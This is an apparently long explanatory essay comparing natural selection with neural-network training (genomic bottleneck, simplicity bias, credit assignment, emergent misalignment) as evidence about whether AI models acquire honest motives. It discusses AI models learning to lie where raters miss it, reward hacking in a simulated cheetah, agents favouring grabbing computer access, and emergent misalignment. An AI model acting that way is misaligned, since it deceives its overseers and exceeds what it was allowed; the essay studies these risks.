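Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated usable capacity more closely by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so whatever a model gets right it must have memorized. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The result depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on another family of models and got about 0.8 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for factual knowledge. At these rates, a trillion-parameter model could hold between 130 and 580 times as much information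 as the genome. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

The genome's 775 megabytes are also an overestimate, because much of the genome is repetitive DNA with no known use, and the rest specifies the whole body, not just the brain. The synapse figures describe an adult brain, whose wiring depends partly on experience.

Language models also have a bottleneck, though a much looser one than the genome. Gradient descent has to fit a great deal of training data into a smaller set of parameters, as Patel's figures for Llama 3 showed. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize.

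### Zador's argument for wiring rules

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" in an argument that runs as follows:

1. Many animals are competent almost from birth. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt.
2. They have had no time to learn these skills. Some skills do not depend on teaching either: when deer mice of one species grow up with foster mothers of another, they still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.
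3. The genome must therefore carry much of an animal's behaviour.
4. In a large brain, the genome cannot list the connections that produce the behaviour. Zador puts the shortfall at a factor of a million or more, though on his own figures it is nearer half a million.
5. So the genome must encode rules for wiring up a brain, and selection acts on those rules.

The worm *C. elegans* is an exception to step 4. It has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which needs 302², or about 91,000, bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The wiring is largely the same across individuals of one inbred strain, as we would expect if the genome contained such a table.

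A wiring rule can be far shorter than a full description of the network it produces. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Brains seem to contain many repeated modules, and a genome can encode a module once even if the brain contains many copies of it.

Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A limit on what a learner can store may act as a regularizer, meaning that it discourages the learner from fitting accidental details of its data. Rules that fit in the genome have to be fairly generic, which may be why the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring. As evidence that our genome could have been larger, he points out that the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours.

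The lungfish is weak evidence, though. A genome 40 times larger would still be 400 times too small to record one bit per synapse. A species can also have more DNA than selection can keep free of errors. *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity* (Shadrin and Parkhomchuk, 2014) presents a formal model in which the genomes of all species already hold close to the maximum information they can store, with mutation rates near their upper limit. If that is right, more DNA would not have given our ancestors much more room for instructions.

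### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used small "genomic" networks to generate the weights of a much larger one. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the procedure was:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
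2. Label every neuron with ten binary digits. Train the small networks to take the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them.
3. Replace the large network's weights with these outputs, which only approximate the originals.
4. Train the large network briefly again, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

At the end, the small networks generate a complete set of weights, and the experimenters test the large network before any further training. Its performance at this point corresponds to what an animal can do at birth. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on both image tasks.

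| Task | Compression | Accuracy "at birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 parameters generate a network of 636,010. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the network's ability depended on which neurons had strong connections, not just on the number of strong connections. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters compressed about 3,500-fold still played almost perfectly from the start. The human brain would need much more compression, which Diamond puts at 400,000-fold in *DNA to AI*, a press release from Zador's laboratory.

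Compression gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. On the photographs, their learning curves matched those of ordinary networks once Shuvaev and colleagues allowed for the higher starting point. Compression also did not reliably extract general knowledge. A network generated from experience with digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better. The generated weights helped as much as a full copy of the trained ones, though they came from 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer was transferred, networks with generated weights reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for networks with directly copied weights.

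The most suggestive result for arguments about goals comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for moving forward quickly. Ordinary training often produced reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend), with the cheetah tumbling on its head or sliding along on its back. Networks generated with 4.9-fold compression ran normally. They also adapted faster when the experimenters increased gravity by 50%, because the other networks' odd gaits no longer worked and had to be unlearned. But the result covers only one simulated body, and the main learning curves come from four training runs. The procedure also rebuilds the network repeatedly, which could itself discourage fragile tricks.

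Shuvaev and colleagues trained both the large and the small networks by gradient descent, and they fed the large network's learning back into its "genome", a step they call biologically unrealistic. This is an advantage for comparing evolution with AI training, because it separates the bottleneck from natural selection. Developers can evidently add a bottleneck to gradient descent, and doing so can change which solution the training finds. In the digit experiment, the features in the compressed network resembled simple edge detectors, while those in the ordinary network looked more like templates for particular digits.

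*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to memory tasks, such as tracking whether the last two, three or more digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. The main network grows by adding copies of a module, and a second, small network generates the links between successive copies. If training sets the links directly, each new module of 80 neurons adds 6,400 weights to learn, whereas the small network hardly has to grow. The generated links were also very similar from one pair of modules to the next, while directly trained links had nothing in common. In networks with small modules, the generated links withstood random damage better. These results support Zador's claim that a bottleneck favours reusable wiring, at least on tasks that repeat the same operation.

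### Honesty as the shorter solution

In the supplements to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottleneck to explain why some people really are honest and loyal, and why they do not expect the same of AI:

1. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends.
2. An animal can seem a good friend by being one, or by pretending whenever pretending pays.
3. Skilful pretence requires knowing when a lie is safe. A small genome cannot hold a complete guide to lying, and people had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out the exceptions for themselves.
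4. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler way to get the same behaviour, and natural selection strongly favours simple solutions.
5. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce honest-looking behaviour without a system that cares about honesty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general disposition to honesty takes 1,000 bits to store and each exception, a type of situation in which to lie, takes another 100. A genome with 5,000 bits available for these has room for 40 exceptions. A trillion-parameter model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter has room for 36 billion. But the model will learn an exception only if lying in that situation improves its score, so the extra room makes no difference if the people who rate its answers catch every lie. If they regularly miss one kind of lie, gradient descent can store that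 exception even when it is too minor for a genome to have room for it. The argument therefore depends on flawed feedback as well as large capacity.

In another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about how kindness could have required so little genetic information. Early humans had to predict each other and could use their own brains as models. The machinery for imagining someone else's experience was not fully separate from a person's own feelings, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. A network has no such shortcut at the start of training because it has neither a humanlike body nor a humanlike brain.

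Other animals complicate the argument. Zador notes that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so lions, which kill their rivals' cubs, evolved under much the same bottleneck as humans. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention the lions. A small genome is therefore not enough to produce friendship, and F in the schema of premises has to become something like "a small genome, in a species that depended on allies, at a stage when its members could not yet calculate when to betray them". The bottleneck then explains less, but kindness in AI is no more likely, because a longer list of conditions is harder for training to meet.

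Language models might learn kindness from human writing instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can imitate friendly people without being friendly. That is a fair point about pretraining, but in post-training developers reward a model for behaving like one fairly consistent character across many kinds of task. Whether the model learns a general disposition or a long list of cases depends partly on how strongly training favours simple solutions.

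### Simplicity bias in neural networks

A network can have a huge capacity and still tend towards simple solutions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions from inputs to answers. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Almost no function would have come up twice if all were equally likely, but simple functions came up far more often than that. A function counts as simple here if a computer can compress its list of 128 answers into a short description. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

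Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test half. Networks trained by a variant of SGD did much better than that when the target function was simple, but they also did badly when it was very complex.

How well a network generalized depended heavily on the strength of this bias. Starting one type of network from larger random weights weakened its bias toward simplicity. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so complex functions together had most of the probability, and the network generalized poorly.

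These results weaken step 5 of the honesty argument, because room for billions of exceptions does not mean training will tend to use it. Ordinary training practice may strengthen the preference further. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that keeping a network's weights small, which developers commonly do, strongly favours functions that a short program can compute. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simplicity and claim only that natural selection's is much sharper, but they give no measurement of either bias.

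Evolution's preference for simplicity is also not due only to the size of the genome. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) traces it to mutation. Symmetrical structures take less information to describe, so random mutations are more likely to produce them, even before selection acts. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same pattern in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a toy model of bodily development. The physicist Ard Louis co-authored both the 2022 study, which covers protein symmetry, and the study of networks, and the two use similar mathematics. Evolution and gradient descent share this bias toward simplicity, and the genomic bottleneck adds to it in evolution.

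Even so, a bias towards simplicity does not guarantee honesty. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that a proof links the simplicity of a whole class of models to good performance on new data, but that no such proof exists for the simplicity of an individual network. Training could also strongly prefer simple solutions without preferring the ones that were simple for a genome, because what counts as simple depends on the system that encodes it. "Be honest unless a lie is safe" may be hard to encode in genes that act through the growth of a brain, but it may need few extra parameters in a network that has already learned from human writing to judge what other people know. The same network has learned a lot about both honest people and swindlers, so post-training could bring out either character with little change.

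### Goals that a genome cannot specify

The bottleneck also bears on the claim that humans missed evolution's target. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, selection had to find a genome that would make people want a particular goal regardless of the environment they grew up in. Brains that care only about genetic fitness are surely possible, but there may be no genome of reasonable size that reliably builds one. If so, evolution's failure to produce such brains is extremely weak evidence about gradient descent, which trains the "brain" directly. It would be better evidence about whether a developer could give an AI the right goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

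The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that abstract goals are hard for genes to specify. He observes that nobody can write a program, before a neural network is trained, that will later find the network's concept of a tree, because nobody knows in advance where in the network the concept will form or how it will be encoded. The same problem applies to genes. A person's concept of death forms during life, at no predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot specify a circuit that makes the person afraid whenever they think about death. Turner concludes that genes also cannot specify circuits that respond to thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner, one's family, or another person's higher status.

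The senses are different because their wiring starts from predictable places. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells that leave the eye, and the detector could then trigger a reward. Turner thinks human values grow out of fairly simple circuits like this one, combined with a great deal of learning. The obstacle he describes is locating a concept in the brain, not finding space in the genome to describe it, so a genome ten times larger would not remove it.

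A circuit could detect a concept by checking a fixed location in the brain if the concept formed in roughly the same place in everybody. Turner argues that such a circuit cannot be the main reason people care about others, because people blind from birth have very differently organized brains and still care. He doesn't rule out that evolution found some other way for genes to detect several such thoughts. At different times he has put the chance of that between 3% and 8%.

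Commenters on the essay thought this was too low. One argued that organisms were regulating hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had large brains, so genes could tie a new brain's learning to those older systems, through signals from inside the body, instead of to raw sights and sounds. Turner agreed that this made him more uncertain but did not see how it made love of family easier to specify. Another commenter proposed that a crude innate detector only needs to match the right concept briefly, early in life, after which the learned concept can take over. Imprinting works somewhat like this, in that a newly hatched bird follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother.

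*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people, to criticize Turner's view. But heritable values are compatible with that view, because genes that alter how rewarding company or novelty feels would lead people to learn different values. A commenter on it guesses that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

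The commenters' mechanisms might well let genes attach a motive to a mother or to food, because each comes with a cue that is present early in life. Genetic fitness has no such cue, since it shows only in the number of descendants. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky accepted that a creature could in principle be born with fitness as its goal and the knowledge to pursue it. But he argued that rewards, like the squirrels' urge to hide nuts, evolved long before any brain could plan ahead, and that evolution could not redesign the whole arrangement at once. On this account, evolutionary history and the size of the genome were both obstacles to such a creature evolving.

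A language model does not face these obstacles, because its training data describes its developers' aims and backpropagation can adjust the parameters that represent a concept without anyone knowing where they are. This is a good reason to give the human example less weight, but training could still fail, because a system can represent a goal without adopting it. Soares illustrates this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* with an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build a being that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people who fully understand genetic fitness would find this offer abhorrent.

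Still, people learn about genetic fitness after they already have other values, and their brains do not reward them for pursuing it. Post-training rewards a model for doing what its developers want when the model already understands what that is. Soares's example therefore shows that understanding a goal is not enough to make a learner pursue it, but it does not test what happens when training also rewards that goal. However, the model also understands what its raters will approve of, and the reward cannot favour doing what developers want over seeking approval when both lead to the same answer.

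The fitness argument and the honesty argument are also in some tension. If Turner is right, genes cannot directly make someone a true friend, because they cannot specify a circuit that recognizes thoughts about friends. They can supply only simple rewards, from which most children learn to care about other people. That would encourage developers, since it would mean a short specification can be enough. But the specification can be short only because a human brain and a human childhood supply what it leaves out.

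### A network with a genome

Would a network trained through a small "genome" have more animal-like drives? Suppose a developer used the method of Shuvaev and colleagues to generate a trillion-parameter model from a network of 390 million parameters, which at 16 bits each take up as much space as the human genome. The compression would be about 2,600-fold, less than the researchers achieved on BeamRider, although predicting text is much harder than playing that game.

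If the score still depended only on predicting text, the model would lose most of its facts and keep the patterns that recur throughout the text, such as grammar. Hunger would be no more useful to it than to an ordinary language model, and any fear of death would still come from the text it imitated.

Suppose the score covered a whole lifetime in a simulated world, where the network had to find energy, avoid injury and learn as it went. Drives would be useful with or without a bottleneck, but the bottleneck could change their form. An ordinary network has room for separate responses to 10,000 kinds of food and danger. With a small genome, it would take less space to encode "low energy is bad" and leave the rest to learning. Like animals' drives, the resulting ones would be few, broad and tied to signals available from birth. HalfCheetah's normal gait under compression is some evidence for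 this, but the network that learned digits and then struggled with clothing is evidence against it, because its compressed solution was specialized.

If the world contained other agents, a small genome might favour real friendliness or a lion's way of dealing with rivals, depending on how often the agents met and what they could gain from each other. A developer could test Yudkowsky and Soares's argument by varying the size of the genome in the same world, then creating a situation in which lying benefits the agents for the first time. If they are right, agents with smaller genomes should stay honest more often. Neither Shuvaev and colleagues nor Hamidi and colleagues included other agents for a network to befriend or deceive.

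## Credit assignment in evolution and in training

Genome size limits how much information evolution can store. How fast natural selection fills that space depends on credit assignment, which means working out what caused a good or bad result. Credit can be assigned across parts, to the gene or weight that helped, or across time, to the action that helped. If a fox raises six cubs instead of four, the cause may be one of its genes or its decision one night to hunt in a different field.

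| Process | Credit across parts | Credit across time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Whether a gene's carriers leave more offspring on average | None within a life, which counts only through its total of offspring |
| Pretraining | A separate slope for every weight | A separate score for every token |
| Reinforcement learning on final outcomes | A separate slope for every weight | One score for the whole series of actions |

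### How backpropagation gives every weight its own slope

In the earlier four-parameter network, where the prediction was −2 and the right answer was 0, the backward pass to w₁ also gives the other three slopes along the way:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is −2. The network adds b₂ directly to the prediction, so the slope for b₂ is also −2.
2. The network multiplies w₂ by the hidden unit's output of 1.5, so the slope for w₂ is −2 × 1.5 = −3.
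3. Going back through w₂, which is −2, gives −2 × −2 = 4 at the hidden unit. This is the slope for b₁.
4. The network multiplies w₁ by the input, which is 1, so the slope for w₁ is 4 × 1 = 4.

Backpropagation computes each intermediate derivative once and reuses it to compute the derivatives for earlier steps. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of such methods, the whole gradient takes less than six times as much computation as running the function once, and typically two or three times as much. It also takes more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results from running the function.

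These slopes are exact, but each describes only the effect of slightly changing one weight while the others stay the same. If b₁ had been −1.5, the sum inside the hidden unit would be −0.5, so the unit would output zero and the slopes for w₁, b₁ and w₂ would all be zero. Gradient descent could not switch the unit back on using this example, even if an active unit would be very useful, but a large mutation could. If Anyone Builds It similarly concedes in its supplement on AIs and evolved species that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks, because it tries out different ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed structure.

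### How selection credits a gene

Selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, and that number doesn't show which gene was responsible. A gene becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring on average, whatever the reason.

Luck makes this a weak signal. Suppose a gene raises the average number of surviving offspring from 2 to 2.02, and the number varies by chance with a variance of about 2. In a single generation, it would take about 10,000 carriers and 10,000 non-carriers for the gene's effect to be as large as the typical chance difference between the two groups. The advantage adds up over many generations, but a new mutation begins in one animal. By a standard approximation, a mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population.

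Recombination helps natural selection assign credit to individual genes because it keeps combining each gene with different sets of other genes. The gene's average success then comes to reflect its own effect, much as random assignment in a drug trial isolates the effect of the drug. This can happen for thousands of genes at once in a single population.

### The cost of random trials

It is possible to work out how much an optimizer loses by not having backpropagation. Suppose a network has n parameters, and g is the true gradient, the list of their n slopes. A procedure that uses only random trials could estimate g like this:

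1. Draw a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each parameter. Together these numbers form a direction, v.
2. Measure how steeply the loss rises when all the parameters move together in that direction. This is a single number, the sum of gⱼvⱼ over all the parameters.
3. Multiply v by that number to get an estimate of the gradient.
4. Repeat N times and average the estimates.

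For parameter i, one trial gives gᵢvᵢ² plus the sum of gⱼvⱼvᵢ over all the other parameters. The average of vᵢ² is 1 and the average of vⱼvᵢ is 0, so the estimate is right on average, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) proves. But the n − 1 terms from the other parameters vary from trial to trial.

Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, derived the size of this noise. Leaving aside any noise from the choice of training examples, the first term has a variance of 2gᵢ², and each of the others adds gⱼ². Write |g|² for the sum of all the squared slopes. Adding up the variances for all n parameters gives (n + 1)|g|², and averaging over N trials divides it by N:

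expected squared error = (n + 1)|g|² / N

The error equals the signal, |g|², when N is n + 1. For a network with a million parameters, the formula gives:

| Trials | Squared error, as a multiple of the signal | Rough match with the true direction (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

Backpropagation finds the exact gradient with two or three times the computation of one run of the model, so even a rough estimate from random trials takes hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as backpropagation.

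An optimizer could instead take a tiny step after every trial and let the errors in its estimates cancel over time. This does not save much if the loss curves equally in every direction. With n parameters, the best step after a single trial then makes 1/(n + 2) as much progress as the best step with the exact gradient, so in a model with a million parameters, a million tiny steps make about as much progress as one exact step. If the loss curves appreciably in only 100 directions, however, random movement in the others does almost no harm, and about a hundred tiny steps are enough. The number of parameters can therefore greatly overstate how many trials are needed, and experimenters have fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 random variants per step.

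Using the network's structure also reduces the number of trials needed. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Ren and colleagues showed that randomly varying the outputs instead of the weights reduces the number of trials from about a million to about a thousand, because each weight's effect on its output can be calculated from the known inputs. They also gave small parts of the network their own losses. Their method matched backpropagation on two small image tasks but not on larger ones. Three years later, *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025) reported that existing methods of this kind still worked poorly beyond small networks, and that attempts to reduce the noise in their gradient estimates had introduced systematic errors.

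Natural selection uses even less information. It acts on differences in how individuals fare, which depend on luck as well as genes, without measuring how fitness changes along a given direction. Large populations make up for this with many simultaneous trials, repeated over millions of generations.

### Bits per generation

Another way to compare the two processes is by how much information each can gain in one round. For natural selection, published limits range from a small fraction of a bit to many thousands of bits per generation.

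The simplest argument is based on how many offspring survive. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky considers two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive. Selecting one in eight supplies at most three bits of information, since three yes-or-no choices distinguish eight possibilities. He later added that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match the essay's result.

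Robert Worden had published a stricter limit in 1995, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. He derived it from the strength of selection and accounted for sexual reproduction. The physicist David MacKay then argued that sex makes a large difference. He found that a population gains up to about one bit per generation without recombination, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it, where G is the size of the genome in bits.

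To see where the square root comes from, suppose a genome has a million sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness depends on how many are right. If each site has an even chance of being right, the number of right sites averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Letting only the better half breed raises that average by about 400. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes and produces new variation, so nearly all the sites could be right after a few thousand generations, an average gain of hundreds of bits per generation. Without recombination, good mutations that arise in different families cannot combine in one descendant, and the families compete instead.

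Worden objected that in real organisms the effects of genes do not simply add up, and he maintains that his own limit still holds. The most general treatment is by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection makes some outcomes more likely than they would be by chance. If selection fixes particular bases at n sites, for example, the genome gains 2n bits. They prove that

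bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population, C measures how much fitness varies within it, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The earlier limits were close to C alone, and they hold when selection is so strong that it fixes a gene almost at once. Weak selection on many genes is up to N times as efficient, because more of it affects whether a gene spreads and less affects how fast.

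With a population of 10,000, two parents and a C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could determine a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have undone earlier progress. Their bound holds even if gene effects are not additive, so Worden's objection to MacKay does not apply to it. But it does not show how close real populations come to the limit.

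These figures can be compared with a training batch for Llama 3, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each batch contains four million tokens, training takes 3.75 million batches. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the finished model can hold about 250 billion bits, or roughly 67,000 per batch. That is over 100 times the 600-bit ceiling and about 22,000 times Yudkowsky's three bits. This rough estimate assumes that the model ends up full and that a measurement on much smaller models still applies.

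If Anyone Builds It says that natural selection added "a handful" of bits of information per generation in our ancestors. The proof by Hledík and colleagues means we can't be sure the figure was so low, but the claim that training learns much faster holds even at 600 bits. The comparison doesn't account for what the bits encode. A few bits that alter how a whole brain grows may affect behaviour more than thousands that record the capitals of countries.

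### One reward for a long series of actions

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning on final outcomes, the model might write a long proof or work for hours on a program before it receives a single score.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the basic method, called REINFORCE, as it applies to language models. For one answer, training moves the weights in proportion to

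(R − b) × the slope of the log-probability of the answer

R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier, R − b. Backpropagation computes exactly how each weight affects the probability of each token, but not which tokens led to the reward. The reward may come from a program that checks the final answer, and the method never differentiates that program.

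Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem and one passes. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing answer gets a credit of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If one of the failed answers contains nine correct steps and one mistake, training discourages all ten steps equally. The correct steps regain credit only because they also appear in answers that pass. Selection credits genes in much the same way, according to the success of the bodies that carry them. A useless habit can also gain credit if it tends to appear in the same answers as a good method.

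Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, puts a school-level maths problem at about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong action on turn 3 makes such a run fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

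A pass or fail also carries little information: at most one bit per attempt, and about 0.08 bits on average if only 1% of attempts succeed. An agent could therefore write 131,000 tokens and get less than the three bits that Yudkowsky allowed for a generation of selection. The developer can still run far more attempts than there are generations of selection, and every attempt starts from a model that has learned much from text.

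Developers are trying to assign credit more finely. Zhang found 56 methods for doing this, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Some use a second model to score intermediate steps, and others restart an answer from the middle several times to see how often it succeeds. Zhang proves that if an experimenter restores exactly the same state and tries a different action, the average difference in reward measures what the original action contributed.

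Records of past attempts are not always enough to determine whether an action helps on average. Suppose an agent retries a command whenever a hidden fault is present, never retries otherwise, and always succeeds. Retrying might be essential when the fault is present and harmless when it is absent, in which case it helps on average. Or it might be unnecessary when the fault is present and ruin the task when it is absent, in which case it hurts on average. The records would be identical in both cases.

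### Why evolution might need drives and training might not

People sometimes use the difference in credit assignment to argue that AI systems need not share the general drives of animals. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Selection acts on the total result of a life, so it cannot correct an animal's choice when the animal makes it.
2. Genes have to influence behaviour in situations that may not arise until years later, including some that no ancestor met.
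3. Selection therefore favoured general drives such as hunger, fear and attachment, which give fairly good guidance in many situations. It also favoured brains that treat food and pain as rewards and so correct themselves.
4. Training can correct a model's response at each step, in an enormous number of situations.
5. Training can therefore produce the right response in each situation without a general drive behind it.

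In the earlier schema, F is the lack of correction during life, and premise 3 is false because training provides that correction. The argument counts against expecting AIs to have an inborn fear of death or hunger for power, and equally against expecting them to have sympathy, if sympathy is also a drive that evolved because selection could not correct individual acts.

Consistent with this, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed in 2025 that the language models of 2024 were mostly large collections of shallow patterns of behaviour, with some deeper structures, rather than systems organized as animals are. They calculated that a model such as Llama 3.1 performs only about 500 sequential operations per token, while training can give it a vast number of patterns. They called their view of the 2024 models a wild guess, and they already thought that the models of 2025 were less shallow.

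Step 4 is true of pretraining and of post-training on example answers, but much less true of training an agent that receives one score after 64 turns. Suppose developers train an agent on 1,000 long tasks, each with its own trick, and one general habit, such as getting as much access to the computer as possible, helps slightly in all of them. The habit gains credit on every task, while each trick gains credit on only one. Because chance errors partly cancel across tasks, a habit whose effect on each task is the same size as a trick's stands out from the noise about 32 times as clearly (the square root of 1,000). Outcome-based training on varied tasks can therefore favour general dispositions for much the same reason that evolution did. Which dispositions it favours depends on the tasks. If shutting the agent down never affects its score, for example, this process does not favour avoiding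 shutdown.

Step 5 also shows only that training could succeed without producing general dispositions. A network may still learn one because a single disposition is simpler than a long list of responses, and experiments on simplicity bias suggest that networks are often biased towards simple solutions. By-products are another reason to doubt that correcting each step affects only the behaviour being corrected.

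### Hitchhiking and genes with several effects

Natural selection can spread a gene variant that does nothing useful if it sits near a beneficial one on the same chromosome, an effect called genetic hitchhiking. Suppose a mutation with a 5% advantage arises next to a variant with a 1% disadvantage. Together they have an advantage of about 4% and could take over a population of 10,000 in about 460 generations.

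Recombination can separate a good mutation from a harmful variant before both spread, if the two are far enough apart on the chromosome. If it separates them with probability r in each generation, about (1 − r)⁴⁶⁰ of the original association remains after 460 generations. With r = 0.0001, 95% remains, so the harmful variant spreads too. With r = 0.01, only 1% remains, and most copies of the good mutation have been separated from the harmful variant.

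Backpropagation does not confuse neighbouring weights in this way, because each weight gets its own slope. But something similar can happen through the data. Suppose a model has to predict whether people will approve of an answer, and it uses two cues:

prediction = w₁ × (1 if the answer is correct) + w₂ × (1 if it sounds confident)

In the training data, every correct answer also sounds confident and people approve of it, so the right prediction is 1. If the weights on correctness and confidence both start at zero, they receive identical slopes at every step and end up at ½. The model then gives a confident wrong answer a score of ½, although confidence had nothing to do with people's approval. This happens even though every slope was exact, because the data never separated the two cues, just as recombination may fail to separate two neighbouring genes. Adding examples of confident wrong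 answers that people rejected would push the weight on confidence back to zero.

Some genes have several effects, which biologists call pleiotropy. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Recombination cannot separate these effects because they come from the same gene. Weights can also have several effects, as in the earlier example where rewarding behaviour A also strengthened behaviour B. A small step that strengthens A changes B by the learning rate times the sum, over all weights, of A's slope times B's slope. This change is zero only if the two behaviours depend on different weights or the products cancel. Exact credit assignment does not prevent these side effects, because it correctly changes the weights that A depends on, and B can depend on the same weights.

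### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is probably the most worrying by-product of this kind. Developers train a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, and it then behaves badly on questions that have little to do with them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, because it is much stronger on some questions than on others. They looked for its causes in three places:

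- **The course of training.** They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They did not find strong runs that achieved this.
- **The model before the narrow training.** They recorded the activity of the network's internal units as it read each test question. From this activity alone they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the narrow training.
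- **The change inside the network.** The narrow training shifted internal activity in fairly similar ways for the training examples and for the unrelated test questions.

The last two results look more like a gene with several effects than like hitchhiking. The model seems to use some of the same internal machinery for the narrow examples and the unrelated questions, and that machinery existed before the narrow training, so changing it for one changes it for the other. If so, a different learning schedule would be unlikely to separate the two effects. This is an interpretation, since overlapping activity does not prove that the shared machinery causes the bad answers.

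This counts against the argument about drives, because correcting a model on narrow examples can change how it behaves in general. But it is weaker evidence that AI systems will have animal drives, because which changes spread depends on what the model already represents, and most of that comes from human writing. The unevenness also suggests that the model has not acquired one consistent motive that governs everything it does.

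Selection partly makes up for its crude credit assignment because an animal's number of offspring reflects everything that affected its reproduction, including the side effects of its genes. If a gene for boldness also makes animals neglect their young, the neglect counts against the gene. In training, a side effect counts only if it alters the score on the training examples. If no example involved medicine, a model that learned to write persuasive advertisements could also become less honest about medicine without the dishonesty affecting its score. Developers can add medical examples, but they first have to suspect the problem.

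### Correct outputs and the motives behind them

Even if training tested every relevant kind of behaviour, exact slopes would not necessarily give a model the intended motives. If honesty and a wish for approval lead to the same answers throughout training, the slope between them is zero, as in the squirrel example. Backpropagation can calculate that slope more accurately than selection can estimate it, but the extra accuracy does not favour either motive.

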